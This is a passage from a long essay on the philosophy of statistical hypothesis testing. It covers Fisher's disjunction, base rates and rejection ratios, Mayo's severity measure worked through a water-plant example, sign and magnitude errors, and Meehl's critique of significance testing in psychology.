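Pearson seems never to have held the behavioural view as firmly as Neyman did. Mayo (1992), in *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?*, argues that he rejected its key features, and that Neyman-Pearson theory grew out of the aim of learning what causes experimental results. *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory* (Birnbaum, 1977) prints notes that Pearson wrote in 1974. He wrote that his outlook in the 1920s and 1930s "would have been what you term evidential", and he regretted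 that people had since concentrated on behavioural interpretations, often "to an absurd extent".

### Fisher's disjunction

Fisher took a very improbable result as evidence against the null. *Bayesianism vs. Frequentism in Statistical Inference* (Sprenger, 2013) quotes his reasoning: "either an exceptionally rare chance has occurred, or the theory is not true." The philosopher Ian Hacking named this Fisher's disjunction.

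The logic is sound, but it doesn't establish which of the two possibilities is more probable. The rare chance isn't necessarily the less probable one, though it is easy to assume so.

An example from Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson shows how wrong this can be. A company makes two types of urn, each with 100 balls:

| Type of urn | Ruby | Scarlet | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 50 | 49 |
| B | 0 | 49 | 51 |

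Someone finds one of these urns, takes "it is type R" as the null, and draws a ruby ball. Under the null, this draw had a probability of only 0.01, and no possible result was less probable. So either a rare chance has occurred or the urn is not type R. But type B urns contain no ruby balls, so the urn must be type R and the rare chance has occurred.

Fisher's reasoning is somewhat more persuasive if one doubts that the urn came from this company. Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson imagine drawing three ruby balls in a row, replacing the ball each time. The draws still rule out type B, but their probability under type R is one in a million, so a sensible person would begin to suspect that the urn was of neither type. As with the 500 heads in a row, this suspicion still depends on having some alternative in mind, perhaps an urn full of ruby balls.

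In *The Logic of Tests of Significance*, Spielman (1974) judged Fisher's reasoning far more cogent than its critics had realised, but still not sufficient for its conclusions. According to Sprenger, Spielman argued that an improbable result supports a real effect only if the effect would make that result much more probable. This condition deals with the ruby ball, because type B would have made that result impossible.

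It doesn't deal with Sprenger's next example. A blood donor takes a routine HIV test that is correct 99% of the time, whether or not the person is infected. One person in 10,000 in the population is infected. The donor tests positive, which has a probability of 0.01 if the donor is uninfected and 0.99 if infected. Among a million such donors, 100 would be infected and 99 of them would test positive, but so would 9,999 of the uninfected. The positive result therefore raises the donor's probability of being infected from 0.01% to only about 1%.

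### How many rejections are correct

The same arithmetic applies to a set of scientific studies. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses at an alpha of 0.05, where the effect is real in 100 cases and the null is true in the other 900.

| | Power 0.8 | Power 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections among the 100 real effects | 80 | 20 |
| Rejections among the 900 true nulls | 45 | 45 |
| Total rejections | 125 | 65 |
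| Share of rejections that are correct | 64% | 31% |

In both columns, the researchers reject 5% of the true nulls, the rate their rule sets. But 36% of their rejections are mistakes when the power is 0.8, and 69% are when it is 0.2. Alpha is the proportion of true nulls that are rejected, whereas someone reading about a rejection wants to know what proportion of rejections are mistakes.

Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, express this calculation in a form that is easy to remember. They divide power by alpha to get the rejection ratio, which is how many times more probable a rejection is if the alternative is true than if the null is true. Multiplying it by the prior odds gives the odds that a rejection is correct:

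odds of a correct rejection = prior odds × (power ÷ alpha).

With a power of 0.8, the rejection ratio is 16. The prior odds are 1 to 9, so the odds of a correct rejection are 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. With a power of 0.2, the ratio is 4, and the odds fall to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%.

Power still matters after a study has produced a significant result, though researchers often think it doesn't. The rejection ratio is power divided by alpha, so with an alpha of 0.05 it cannot exceed 20, and with a power of 0.25 it is only 5, which Bayarri and colleagues say "hardly inspires confidence". A stricter alpha usually raises the ratio. If a study of a normal mean has a power of 0.8 at a two-sided alpha of 0.05, its power at 0.01 is about 0.59. The ratio rises from 16 to 59 and the share of correct rejections from 64% to 87%, but the researchers miss 41 of the 100 real effects instead of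 20.

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis used a version of this formula in 2005 to argue that most published research findings are false. According to Sprenger, this requires the odds of a real effect among the hypotheses tested to be lower than alpha divided by power. At an alpha of 0.05, that means fewer than one real effect for every 16 true nulls if power is 0.8, or fewer than one for every four if power is 0.2. Sprenger thinks the condition will typically hold, but that doesn't follow from the formula, because the share of real effects depends on what researchers in a field choose to test and may differ greatly between fields.

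The calculation also depends on nulls often being true, or nearly so. Bayarri and colleagues contrast two cancer trials. Adding steroids to chemotherapy might well have no effect, so a null of zero effect deserves a substantial prior probability. A new radiation therapy is very unlikely to work exactly as well as chemotherapy, so it makes more sense to test which is better, and the problem is much less severe.

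A rejection is correct in this sense whenever the null is false. The formula uses either the power against one chosen member of the alternative or a weighted average of the power against several. At the water plant, the rejection ratio is 7 for a mean of 151, 22 for 152 and 43 for 154. Someone who knew only that the inspectors had rejected 150 would have evidence of 43 to 1 for 154 over 150. If they also knew that the average was 152, halfway between the two, they would have no evidence for either over the other. Bayarri and colleagues therefore recommend using the rejection ratio to plan a study and a ratio based on the actual data to report its results.

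### Does classical testing commit a fallacy?

The base-rate fallacy is confusing the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The blood donor would commit it by concluding that an infection was 99% certain. In 1997 the philosopher Colin Howson argued that classical testing involves this fallacy, criticizing Mayo's account of testing as "demonstrably unsound".

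In *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, Dethier (2025) reconstructs the charge that classical testing commits this fallacy, using a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is wrong 5% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. A randomly chosen person tests positive. A positive result is improbable if the person is healthy, so a classical tester should apparently reject "healthy" and conclude that the person is sick. But the probability that the person is sick is only about 1.9%. Howson wrote that anyone who made a habit of this inference "will be wrong nearly all the time".

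Mayo first replied that classical statisticians would not run a hypothesis test here. The person came from a population in which the rate of the disease is known, so classical statisticians would use that rate as the prior probability in Bayes' theorem, like anyone else. They developed tests for a different problem, in which the hypothesis concerns the process that generates the data and no frequency-based prior is available. Dethier finds the same distinction in Fisher, Neyman, Pearson and modern textbooks.

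Howson had anticipated this and answered that one can mathematically treat any hypothesis as a random variable, and that his example met the error-rate conditions for a good test in any case. Dethier replies that it doesn't matter what follows from applying a rule outside the domain its authors gave it. This seems right, and it refutes the charge that the theory itself is fallacious. Researchers who take rejection at the 5% level to mean a 95% probability that the effect is real do commit the fallacy, but that inference is not part of the theory.

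Peter Achinstein, another philosopher, put the objection more carefully. He argued that a good reason to believe a hypothesis requires a high posterior probability, which classical testing doesn't supply even if it involves no fallacy. Mayo answered that scientists want to know how well a test has probed a hypothesis, which differs from how probable the hypothesis is.

Dethier supports Mayo with a lottery example. John will throw his ticket away if the lottery has sold more than 10,000 tickets, because it has then almost certainly lost. But the number of tickets sold doesn't depend on whether his ticket won, so he would have thrown a winning ticket away just as readily. His two error rates therefore add up to 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. Many philosophers hold that John doesn't *know* his ticket lost, because knowledge requires a belief that would have been different if the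 facts had been. Unlike a posterior probability, error rates measure something like this dependence on the facts.

The lottery example shows that one might want more than a high posterior probability, but not that one can do without it. Dethier claims only that error rates measure one necessary part of knowledge. An engineer deciding whether to shut down a plant has good reason to ask how probable it is that the water is too hot, as well as how good the test was.

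Mayo also turned the base-rate argument against the Bayesians. Isaac lives in a town, Fewready, where only one resident in 1,000 is ready for college. He passes a college-readiness test with error rates of 5%. If the town's rate is used as his prior probability, the probability that he is ready is still under 2%, so passing makes little practical difference. Dethier finds this disturbing, especially in a country where a person's address is often a good proxy for race. But he doubts it will persuade committed Bayesians, who can reply that a bad prior leads to a bad conclusion, just as a false premise does in logic.

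Isaac's case bears on how to use the 64% figure. When a reader picks a rejection at random from a large set of studies, the share of real effects in that set is relevant. Someone who knows a great deal about one hypothesis is closer to Isaac's position, because the success rate of other hypotheses may be a poor guide to this one. That is a reason to choose a different prior, but it doesn't make alpha the probability of a mistake.

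### From the long run to the single case

Neyman's promise concerns a series of tests, but scientists usually read a rejection as evidence about the particular case. Birnbaum thought both readings were legitimate and that people should keep them separate. A lamp manufacturer who rejects a batch decides *to* keep it off the market, whereas a geneticist who rejects the hypothesis that two genes lie on different chromosomes decides *that* there is strong evidence against it. A family might need both kinds of decision if a genetic finding affected whether to have another child.

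For the geneticist's kind of rejection, Birnbaum proposed the confidence concept. It holds that a method for finding "strong evidence" for an alternative is plausible only if it seldom finds such evidence when the null is true and finds it much more often when the alternative is true. A report of "reject" should therefore name both hypotheses and give both error rates. Birnbaum graded several such reports by his own judgement. The last column, which is not his, gives the probability of the verdict under the hypothesis it favours divided by its probability under the other.

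| Verdict | Type I error rate | Type II error rate | Grade | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject null for alternative | 0 | 0.2 | Conclusive | Infinite |
| Reject null for alternative | 0.01 | 0.2 | Very strong | 80 |
| Reject null for alternative | 0.06 | 0.08 | Strong | 15 |
| Reject alternative for null | 0 | 0.2 | Weak | 5 |
| Reject null for alternative | 0.5 | 0.5 | Worthless | 1 |

His grades follow the ratio exactly, and when the null is rejected, that ratio is the rejection ratio of Bayarri and colleagues. So error rates can bear on a single case, at least when we know only the verdict. For example, if a smoke alarm sounds in 80% of fires and on 1% of nights without a fire, hearing it tonight is evidence of a fire tonight, even though both percentages describe many nights.

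Birnbaum admitted that he had no precise theory of the confidence concept. The concept does not determine whether to use a test with error rates of 0.01 and 0.05, one with 0.02 and 0.02, or one with 0.05 and 0.01. A sufficiently extreme result would lead to rejection in all three, with ratios of 95, 49 and 20, so the strength of the evidence from the same data would seem to depend on which test the researcher had chosen.

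Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson show that the trouble can be worse than this. In their second example, type R urns contain 1 ruby ball, 98 scarlet and 1 black, while type B urns contain 1 ruby ball and 99 black. Suppose we vary their test slightly and reject type R if the ball drawn is either black or ruby. Alpha is 0.02 and the power is 1, so the rejection ratio is 50. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same alpha does better. If the ball is black, the evidence favors type B by 99 to 1. If it is ruby, the test still rejects type R, but there is no evidence for either type, because both contain one ruby ball in 100.

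A poor test can also produce excellent evidence. With the first pair of urns, a test that rejects type R on a black ball has a power of 0.51 and an alpha of 0.49, so it is nearly useless. But drawing the ruby ball would prove that the urn is type R.

Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson compare this problem with one in the theory of knowledge. Robert Nozick proposed that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. He then imagined a grandmother in hospital who sees that her grandson is alive. If he had died, her family would have kept it from her and she would still have believed him alive. Yet she obviously knows that he is alive, because she is looking at him. Nozick therefore asked instead whether she would have believed it *on the same basis* if it had been false.

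The corresponding change in statistics is to ask about the observed result as well as the whole critical region. Mayo and Cox (2006) describe a version of inductive behaviour in which the researcher "decides to infer" a conclusion and probability measures the risk of error in doing so. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, attribute much of the long controversy over these tests to confusion about how error rates fixed before seeing the data should guide inferences made afterwards. Their answer is severity, an error probability that depends on the observed result and on the particular claim to be inferred from it.

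## Finding which directions and sizes the result supports

The inspectors' model included no means below 150, so when they rejected 150, they could conclude that the water was too hot. Suppose instead that the repaired system might also overcool the water. The alternative then includes means on both sides of 150, and rejecting 150 alone doesn't show whether the mean is above or below it.

Neyman and Pearson took up this case in the first example of their 1933 paper. No single critical region is best against both hotter and colder water, so the usual two-sided test is a compromise. With an alpha of 5%, split into 2.5% on each side, it rejects 150 if the average is at least 151.96 or at most 148.04. Its power against a mean of 152 is 0.52. A one-sided test with the full 5% on the high side would reject 150 at 151.64 or above and raise that power to 0.64, but it would almost never detect water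 at 148.

### Above, below or undecided

According to *Controlling Type III Errors*, researchers commonly follow a two-sided rejection by concluding that the true mean is on the same side of the null value as the sample average. Alpha and power don't measure how often this conclusion about direction is wrong. If the true mean is 149.9 and the readings average 152, rejecting 150 counts as correct because the mean isn't 150, but concluding that the mean is above 150 is an error. Rice and Krakauer (2023), in *Three-Decision Methods*, conclude that a classical rejection of a single value gives no information about direction unless one also considers this kind of error.

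Henry Kaiser's 1960 remedy was a rule with three possible decisions: the mean is above 150, the mean is below 150, or no decision. The cut-offs are still 151.96 and 148.04, so the rule amounts to two one-sided tests, each at half of alpha. If the true mean is even slightly below 150, the probability of deciding "above" is less than 2.5%. Kaiser called a decision in the wrong direction an error of the third kind. Gelman and his colleagues later called it a Type S error, for "sign".

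Neyman and Pearson had been less strict. If the average was above 150, they tested only against higher means, with the full 5% on that side, and expected no difficulty in practice. But if the true mean is 150, someone who chooses the side after seeing the average will reject it 10% of the time. In 2000, Lyle Jones and John Tukey defended the same cut-offs, arguing that two treatments never have exactly the same effect. If the mean cannot be exactly 150, only one of the two directions can be wrong, so each side can have the full 5%, which gives the test more power. *A five-decision testing procedure to infer on unidimensional parameter* (2017) points out that an exact value is sometimes plausible, such as when one of Einstein's theories predicts it, and combines the two rules. An average of at least 151.96 then supports "above 150", while one between 151.64 and 151.96 supports only "150 or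 above".

The 2.5% limit on sign errors applies to all the tests one might run, so sign errors can make up a much larger share of the tests that lead to a decision. The table gives the figures for Kaiser's rule at the water plant.

| True mean | Decides "above" | Decides "below" | Share of decisions with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% | 39% |
| 150.5 | 7.2% | 0.7% | 9% |
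| 151 | 17% | 0.15% | 0.9% |
| 152 | 52% | 0.004% | 0.007% |

Rice and Krakauer assign a loss of 1 to a sign error, 0.025 to making no decision and 0 to a correct decision. With these losses, deciding is better on average than making no decision only if fewer than one decision in 40 has the wrong sign. At the water plant, this condition fails if the true mean is within about 0.8 degrees of 150, where the power is below 12%. Rice and Krakauer call such a test futile, because ignoring the data would give a smaller average loss.

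Lakens and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, think that people worry too much about sign errors. With a power of one third, only about 0.1% of significant results have the wrong sign. A sceptic can always produce an alarming share by assuming that the true effect is tiny, and that assumption is hard to disprove. They have a point about studies with reasonable power, but in a weak study a sign error is large. The inspectors decide "above" only when their average is at least 151.96, so if they made this error when the true mean was 149.9, they would report water about two degrees too hot when it was slightly too cool.

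Results with the right sign also exaggerate the size of the difference. If the true mean is 151, the sample averages high enough to reject 150 will average about 152.5, so the excess over 150 looks two and a half times as large as it is. Gelman and his colleagues call this a Type M error, for "magnitude". Someone who sees only the rejections therefore can't rely on the observed average as an estimate of the true mean.

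### Severity, worked out for the water plant

A student gets a very high score on a hard exam. Mayo and Spanos say this is good evidence that she has mastered the material, because a student who hadn't would hardly ever score so high. Their definition of severity makes the same demand of a statistical claim. A claim passes a severe test if two conditions hold:

1. The data agree with the claim.
2. If the claim were false, the test would very probably have given a result that agreed with it less well.

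The probability in the second condition is the severity. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo calculates it for the water plant, where the inspectors are again concerned only with means above 150. The claim is that the mean is above 151. The observed average of 152 agrees with this claim, and an average below 152 would be less favourable to it. If the claim were false, the mean would be 151 or lower. With a mean of exactly 151, the observed average is one standard error above the mean, so 84% of averages would fall below it. With a lower mean, the percentage would be greater. For example, it would be 93% with a mean of 150.5. The lowest probability if the claim is false is therefore 0.84, which Mayo takes as the severity.

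For any value *m*, the severity of "the mean is above *m*" is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of (average − *m*) ÷ standard error. It equals 1 minus the p-value from testing *m* instead of 150. The severity of the opposite claim, "the mean is *m* or less", is 1 minus that area.

| *m* | Severity of "above *m*" | Severity of "*m* or less" |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.977 | 0.023 |
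| 151 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 152 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 153 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 154 | 0.023 | 0.977 |

The inspectors have good evidence for "above 150", moderate evidence for "above 151" and no useful evidence for "above 153". They also have good evidence for "154 or less", which they could not have inferred from the rejection alone. Mayo recommends always reporting at least one claim that the data do not support. The claim that the true mean exceeds the observed average is a convenient choice, because its severity is always 0.5 in a test like this one.

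Each severity in the middle column is 1 minus the corresponding power in the table at the start, because the observed average is exactly at the cut-off. For example, the test had a power of 0.84 against a mean of 153, and the severity of "above 153" is 0.16. If water at 153 degrees usually produces averages above 152, then an average of only 152 suggests cooler water. The test's high power against 153 therefore makes this rejection weaker evidence of a mean that high, though people sometimes think it makes the evidence stronger. With an average of 153, the severity of "above 151" would have been 0.977, but the power would have been the same.

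None of these figures is the probability that a claim is true. They also depend on how the reported result was selected. Suppose a regulator tests 20 plants, all discharging water at exactly 150 degrees, and publishes only the highest average. That average will be 152 or higher about 37% of the time, so the severity of "above 150" for the published plant is 0.63 instead of 0.977. Mayo therefore speaks only of an "indication" of severity until someone has checked for such selection and for failures of the model's assumptions.

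### Why the conclusions are inequalities

The average was 152, but a test can't severely probe the claim that the mean is exactly 152. If the mean were 152.01, the claim would be false, yet the readings would look practically the same. Any rule that accepted 152 when the average was close enough to it would therefore accept it almost as often if the mean were 152.01 as if it were 152.

The data can support the claim that the mean is above 150, because every mean that would make it false is at least two standard errors below the observed average of 152. They can also support a range such as "between 150 and 154", because every mean outside it is at least two standard errors from the average. They can't show that the mean is exactly 152, because values just above and below it fit the data almost as well.

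A severity analysis therefore rules out means near 150 and means above 154 with some confidence, but it never singles out one of the means in between.

### The same p-value from more readings

Suppose four teams of inspectors take different numbers of readings, and each team's average is two standard errors above 150. Each team gets a p-value of 0.023 and a severity of 0.977 for the claim "above 150".

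| Readings | Standard error | Average | Severity of "above 151" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 154 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1 | 152 | 0.84 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 151 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 150.2 | practically 0 |

All the teams rejected 150 degrees, but the team with 10,000 readings also has good evidence that the water is below 151. With enough readings, a test will almost certainly reject 150 even if the water is hotter than that by too little to matter.

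Mayo and Spanos illustrate this with a null value of 12, a standard deviation of 2 and an average that is always 1.96 standard errors above 12. For the claim that the mean is greater than 12.1, they give severities of 0.933, 0.833 and 0.500 with 25, 100 and 400 observations. With a standard deviation of 2, the severities would be 0.956, 0.928 and 0.831. Apart from rounding, their figures fit the claim that the mean is greater than 12.2. For both claims, the severity falls as the sample grows.

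Many people expect the opposite. Mayo and Spanos cite a 1963 study by Rosenthal and Gaito, which found that psychologists took a given p-value as stronger evidence against the null if the sample was larger. A larger sample does strengthen the evidence when the *average* is the same. But if the p-value is the same, the average must be closer to the null, so the result indicates a smaller effect. (Bayesians draw a more radical conclusion from such cases, in which a rejection can go together with evidence for the null.)

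### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval gives much of the same information in a more familiar form. At the water plant, the 95% interval (the values that a two-sided 5% test would not reject) runs from 150.04 to 153.96. Over repeated samples, 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true mean, but this doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular interval contains it.

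Rice and Krakauer describe an interval as a large collection of decisions about direction, so moving from direction to size requires no new principle. The inspectors could apply Kaiser's rule to every temperature instead of only to 150. They would decide that the mean is above each value below 150.04 and below each value over 153.96. The interval consists of the values for which they would make no decision.

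Mayo and Spanos object that an interval does not distinguish among the values inside it. The value 153 is inside, so a careless reader might think the data support a mean that high, even though "above 153" has a severity of only 0.16. This is a fair criticism of reporting a single interval, but the inspectors could also report one-sided intervals at other confidence levels. The 84% interval is "above 151" and the 50% interval is "above 152", so the full set of intervals reproduces the severity table. In this example, severity gives the same numbers as the intervals and adds an argument for applying them to the case at hand.

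Intervals have the same weakness as severity when people report results selectively. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) cites van Zwet and colleagues' analysis of 23,551 randomised medical trials. For the p-values that trials most often report as significant, the estimated effects were too large on average, and intervals labelled "95%" contained the true effect only about 90% of the time.

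### Effects large enough to matter

Severities and intervals show how hot the water might be, but not what temperature would do harm. In Mayo's version of the example, 153 degrees is a full emergency for the ecosystem. The inspectors could make this threshold part of the test, as Perezgonzalez proposed, which would raise the cut-off to 155. To rule out 153 or more, they would need an average of at most 151. Their average of 152 falls between 151 and 155, so they know that the water is too warm but not whether there is an emergency. If 400 readings had averaged 152, the inspectors could have ruled out the emergency, because 152 would then be two standard errors below 153.

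Researchers use a minimum-effect test to show that an effect is larger than some threshold, and an equivalence test to show that any effect is smaller than the threshold. If effects in both directions matter, an equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out large positive effects and one to rule out large negative ones. *Beyond “non-significant” results* (2026) recommends this procedure to researchers whose results are not significant, since they otherwise can't tell a negligible effect from an inconclusive study, but it is just as useful after a rejection.

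Patra and Jha use the example of a school district considering a reading app. The district decides in advance that a gain of less than 0.2 standard deviations in test scores would not justify the cost. The table shows three results that a trial of the app might produce. It uses 90% intervals because each end of a 90% interval corresponds to a one-sided test at 5%.

| Estimated gain | Standard error | Two-sided p-value for zero gain | 90% interval | What the district can conclude |
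|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.012 | 0.17 to 0.83 | The app helps, perhaps not enough |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.02 to 0.08 | The app helps, but too little |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | below 0.001 | 0.22 to 0.38 | The app helps enough |

The first two results have the same p-value, but the first is a reason to run a larger trial, while the second is a good reason not to buy the app.

Lakens and colleagues would like minimum-effect tests to replace most tests of zero effect, and they think this would also make the concept of Type S errors redundant. They mention aggression research, where almost everything is slightly correlated with everything else, so rejecting a correlation of zero means little. Other researchers have proposed testing against a correlation of 0.1 instead.

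Somebody has to choose the threshold, preferably before seeing the data, and people with different interests may need different ones. A richer district, for example, might buy the app for a gain of 0.1. A study can easily report both an interval, which lets each reader apply their own threshold, and a minimum-effect test, which gives a known error rate for one decision.

### Does it matter which temperature was normal?

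*A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) argues that one must judge evidence relative to the default hypothesis, and that Mayo's severity measure fails to do so. Its example is a second plant, where water normally leaves at 100 degrees instead of 150. The readings again average 152 with a standard error of 1, and 153 is again an emergency. The severity of "above 153" is still 0.16. Yet the water is 52 degrees hotter than it should be and one degree short of an emergency, so the inspectors clearly need to act.

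Mayo replies that the null value has not disappeared, because it is part of the test statistic and the inspectors still report a result significantly above it. This is true of the report as a whole, but Van Dongen and colleagues are right about the arithmetic, because the disputed number, the severity of "above 153", depends only on the average, the standard error and 153.

Mayo also says that an average so far above 100 would make one suspect the thermometers. It might, but her critics could add to the example that someone had checked them.

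Her other replies are better. If the true mean were 153, the readings would average more than 152 in 84% of cases, so a rule that inferred "above 153" from averages like this one would very often be wrong in just the situation where it mattered. And if 152 supports 153 because it fits 153 so much better than 100, then it supports 154 too, for the same reason. One could exaggerate any effect by choosing a sufficiently bad hypothesis to compare it with. (Mayo regards this as a general fault of comparisons that leave out other possibilities.)

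The normal temperature also doesn't seem relevant to how strongly 100 readings support "above 153", since that claim is about how hot the water is now. The plants differ in how strong the case for acting is. A rise of 52 degrees suggests a serious failure that may be getting worse, which justifies a response even without proof that the water has passed 153. Mayo treats the choice of action as a separate question, and she notes that one can reverse the hypotheses if missing a danger would be the worse mistake. If the inspectors took "153 or more" as their null, the p-value would be 0.16, so they could not reject it and could not declare the water safe.

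The objection has some force if the normal temperature carries information about which means are possible. Suppose a valve at the second plant is either shut, which gives water at 100 degrees, or open, which gives water at 153. An average of 152 would then be overwhelming evidence that the valve was open. Severity gives the same answer if the inspectors include only those two means in their model. "The mean is 153" could then be false only if the mean was 100, and an average below 152 would have been practically certain. So Mayo can accommodate background knowledge that rules some means out. But if the inspectors know only that some means are less plausible than others, they would need prior probabilities to use that knowledge, because the severity calculation doesn't take it into account.

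## Moving from a statistical result to a scientific explanation

Suppose everyone accepts that the discharged water is hotter than 150 degrees, and the plant's manager wants to know why. The repair may have failed, the river that supplies the plant may be unusually warm this week, or the plant may be running above its normal output. Each of these scientific explanations is a substantive hypothesis, which implies a statistical hypothesis but isn't identical to it. All three imply that the mean temperature is above 150 degrees, so rejecting the null hypothesis doesn't favour one over another. More temperature readings would help only if the explanations predicted different temperatures.

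Mayo and Spanos point out that rejecting the null in a Neyman–Pearson test lets one infer only the statistical alternative. If a test indicates that a population's mean blood lead is above the null value, for example, it doesn't establish where the lead came from. Someone who argues "my theory predicts a high mean, the mean is high, so my theory is true" commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because other theories could also predict a high mean.

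Few researchers would openly confuse rejecting a statistical null with confirming the theory behind a study, but the psychologist Paul Meehl, in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), thought they did so in a subtler way. A researcher who finds a p-value below 0.001 tends to feel that the theory has gained support of about 0.999, although the p-value concerns only the statistical null.

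### Explanations that fit the same rejection

*Inferring The Alternative Hypothesis* (Denis, 2001) gives an example from the history of medicine. People who lived near swamps caught malaria more often than others, and a significance test would easily have rejected chance as the reason. Doctors blamed the damp air ("malaria" means "bad air"). They realised only around 1900 that mosquitoes, which also live near swamps, were spreading the disease.

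Denis also discusses a study of hospital patients with depression. The researchers found a significant difference in length of stay between sunny and dim rooms, and concluded that sunny rooms speed recovery. (Denis gives average stays of 18.1 days in bright rooms and 16.9 in dim ones, which imply the opposite, so he has presumably miscopied them.) He suggests that patients may read more in good light and benefit from the reading, or that the staff on the sunny side may be kinder. These explanations predict different results in other studies. If only the reading helps, a sunny room without books should not speed recovery.

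Denis's last example comes from a statistics textbook. Twenty teachers took a French listening test before and after attending a language institute, and their scores rose, with a p-value of 0.00053. The textbook called this strong evidence that the institute was effective. Denis replies that the significance test provides no evidence of this, just as it provides no evidence that the teachers had secretly been on holiday in Paris.

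That goes too far. The p-value can't distinguish between the two explanations, but a reader who knows that the teachers attended the institute, and has no reason to suspect a secret trip, can reasonably prefer the first. A better objection is that people often score higher the second time they take a test. The textbook's study needed a control group of teachers who took the test twice without attending the institute.

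Random assignment rules out many rival explanations at once. If researchers toss a coin to decide which patients get the sunny rooms, the two groups differ in age, illness and reading habits only by chance, and the significance test already allows for chance. Random assignment doesn't rule out differences that arise after the coin toss, such as kinder nurses in the sunny rooms.

In *Confirmationist and falsificationist paradigms of science*, a blog exchange between Gelman and Mayo, Mayo gives an example of a sound inference from a significant result. If an Ebola drug didn't work, a trial would not have shown improved survival. The trial did show improved survival, so there is evidence that the drug works. She thinks psychologists reason the same way when they find that people who unscramble words about cleanliness judge immoral acts less harshly. They assume they would not have found a significant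 effect if their theory were false. The argument fails if something else could have produced the effect.

One reader replied that the first premise was doubtful for Ebola as well. According to this reader, researchers testing the drug ZMapp on monkeys knew which animals had received it and decided when to put the sick ones down. Their expectations could therefore have led them to keep the treated animals alive longer.

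### A worthless theory that succeeds half the time

Meehl argued that in much of psychology a significant result would be weak support for a theory even if nobody made mistakes. He first claimed that a null hypothesis of exactly zero is almost always false there. For example, even a father's religion is likely to be related to how fast his child names colours, because religion varies with social class, and class affects both a child's vocabulary and how much the child wants to please a teacher. For children from two denominations to have exactly the same average speed, every influence on colour-naming would have to be equal in the two groups, or the differences would have to cancel out.

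If the null is false, a large enough study will almost certainly reject it. Meehl asks us to imagine drawing a psychological theory from one urn and an experiment from another, then arbitrarily declaring that the theory predicts a higher average in the experimental group than in the control group. The theory has no bearing on the experiment, but the two averages almost always differ, and in half of such pairings the difference will be in the "predicted" direction. With a large enough sample, a worthless theory therefore passes its test about half the time. This can happen even when alpha is 0.05, because alpha limits how often one rejects a true null, and almost none of these nulls are true.

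In such a study, a correct theory would pass every time and a worthless one half the time, so a correct theory is only twice as likely to pass. Meehl compares this to a weather theory that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

A long run of successes would be more impressive, because a worthless theory would get ten independent predictions of direction right only about once in 1,000 attempts. But predictions in the same field are seldom independent. If all the variables depend partly on family income, a theory that gets one direction right by luck may get most of the others right too.

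Better measurements make psychologists' tests weaker, because they bring the worthless theory's success rate closer to one half. Meehl contrasts this with physics, where a theory usually predicts a number and that number serves as the null hypothesis. Suppose a worthless theory of the water plant predicts a temperature chosen at random between 150 and 170 degrees. With 100 readings, the 95% confidence interval is about 4 degrees wide, so the theory has roughly a 20% chance of surviving the test. With 10,000 readings, the interval is 0.4 degrees wide and the chance falls to 2%.

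*Asking Statistical Questions*, a chapter of an online textbook, quotes a later version of Meehl's weather example. A theory that predicts only that it will rain sometime in April impresses nobody. Predicting rain on exactly 7 days would be a little better, and naming the 7 days would be better still. If the theory also gave the rainfall on each day to a fraction of an inch, people would start to take it seriously, even if they suspected it wasn't quite true.

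Gelman calls the psychologists' approach confirmationist, because they never test their own theory in a way that could show it is wrong. He thinks this can be reasonable while an idea is still too vague to predict much. Researchers who come to like the idea should then make it precise enough to test in that way.

Even a precise prediction depends on more than the theory. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, imagines a study of how introverts and extraverts seek company under stress. To make students anxious, the experimenter falsely tells them that they failed an exam. Good students may not believe it, or may get angry, and poor students may be used to failing. So if the prediction fails, the theory may be wrong, or the experimenter may not have made the students anxious.

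### Fifty-seven thousand students

Meehl and his colleague David Lykken tried out the claim that everything correlates with everything on a 1966 survey of 57,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota. The survey asked about the students' families, religion, hobbies, school clubs and plans. Meehl and Lykken first compared 15 variables, which make 105 pairs, and found a statistically significant relationship in every pair. They then treated each hobby and each type of club as a separate variable. This gave 45 variables and 990 pairs, of which 92% were significant. The median variable had a significant relationship with 41 of the other 44. (Meehl's 1967 paper, written while the analysis was still under way, gives 91%.)

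Some of the results are hard to explain. For example, 83% of the Baptists enjoyed dancing, compared with 68% of the Lutherans. Even among Lutherans, 67% of those in the Missouri Synod sang or played an instrument, compared with 58% in another branch, the ALC. Meehl stressed that these were not Type I errors but "facts about the world". Anyone who matched theories with pairs of variables at random would get an impressive number of confirmations.

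Meehl called these background correlations the crud factor. When a researcher mistakes crud for support for a theory, *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) calls the error a theoretical false positive rather than a statistical one. The researcher correctly rejects the null but is wrong about why it is false. Lowering alpha from 0.05 to 0.005 would not prevent this error in a large study.

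Meehl also estimated how often a worthless theory would succeed in a study of ordinary size. He supposed that two randomly chosen variables have a true correlation of 0.30. If a researcher splits people into a high and a low group on one variable, the groups' averages on the other will differ by about 0.48 standard deviations. With 37 people in each group, the median he found in a few journals, a one-sided test at the 5% level will detect this difference about 64% of the time. The theory has a 50% chance of predicting the right direction, so it succeeds about a third of the time.

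### How large is the background?

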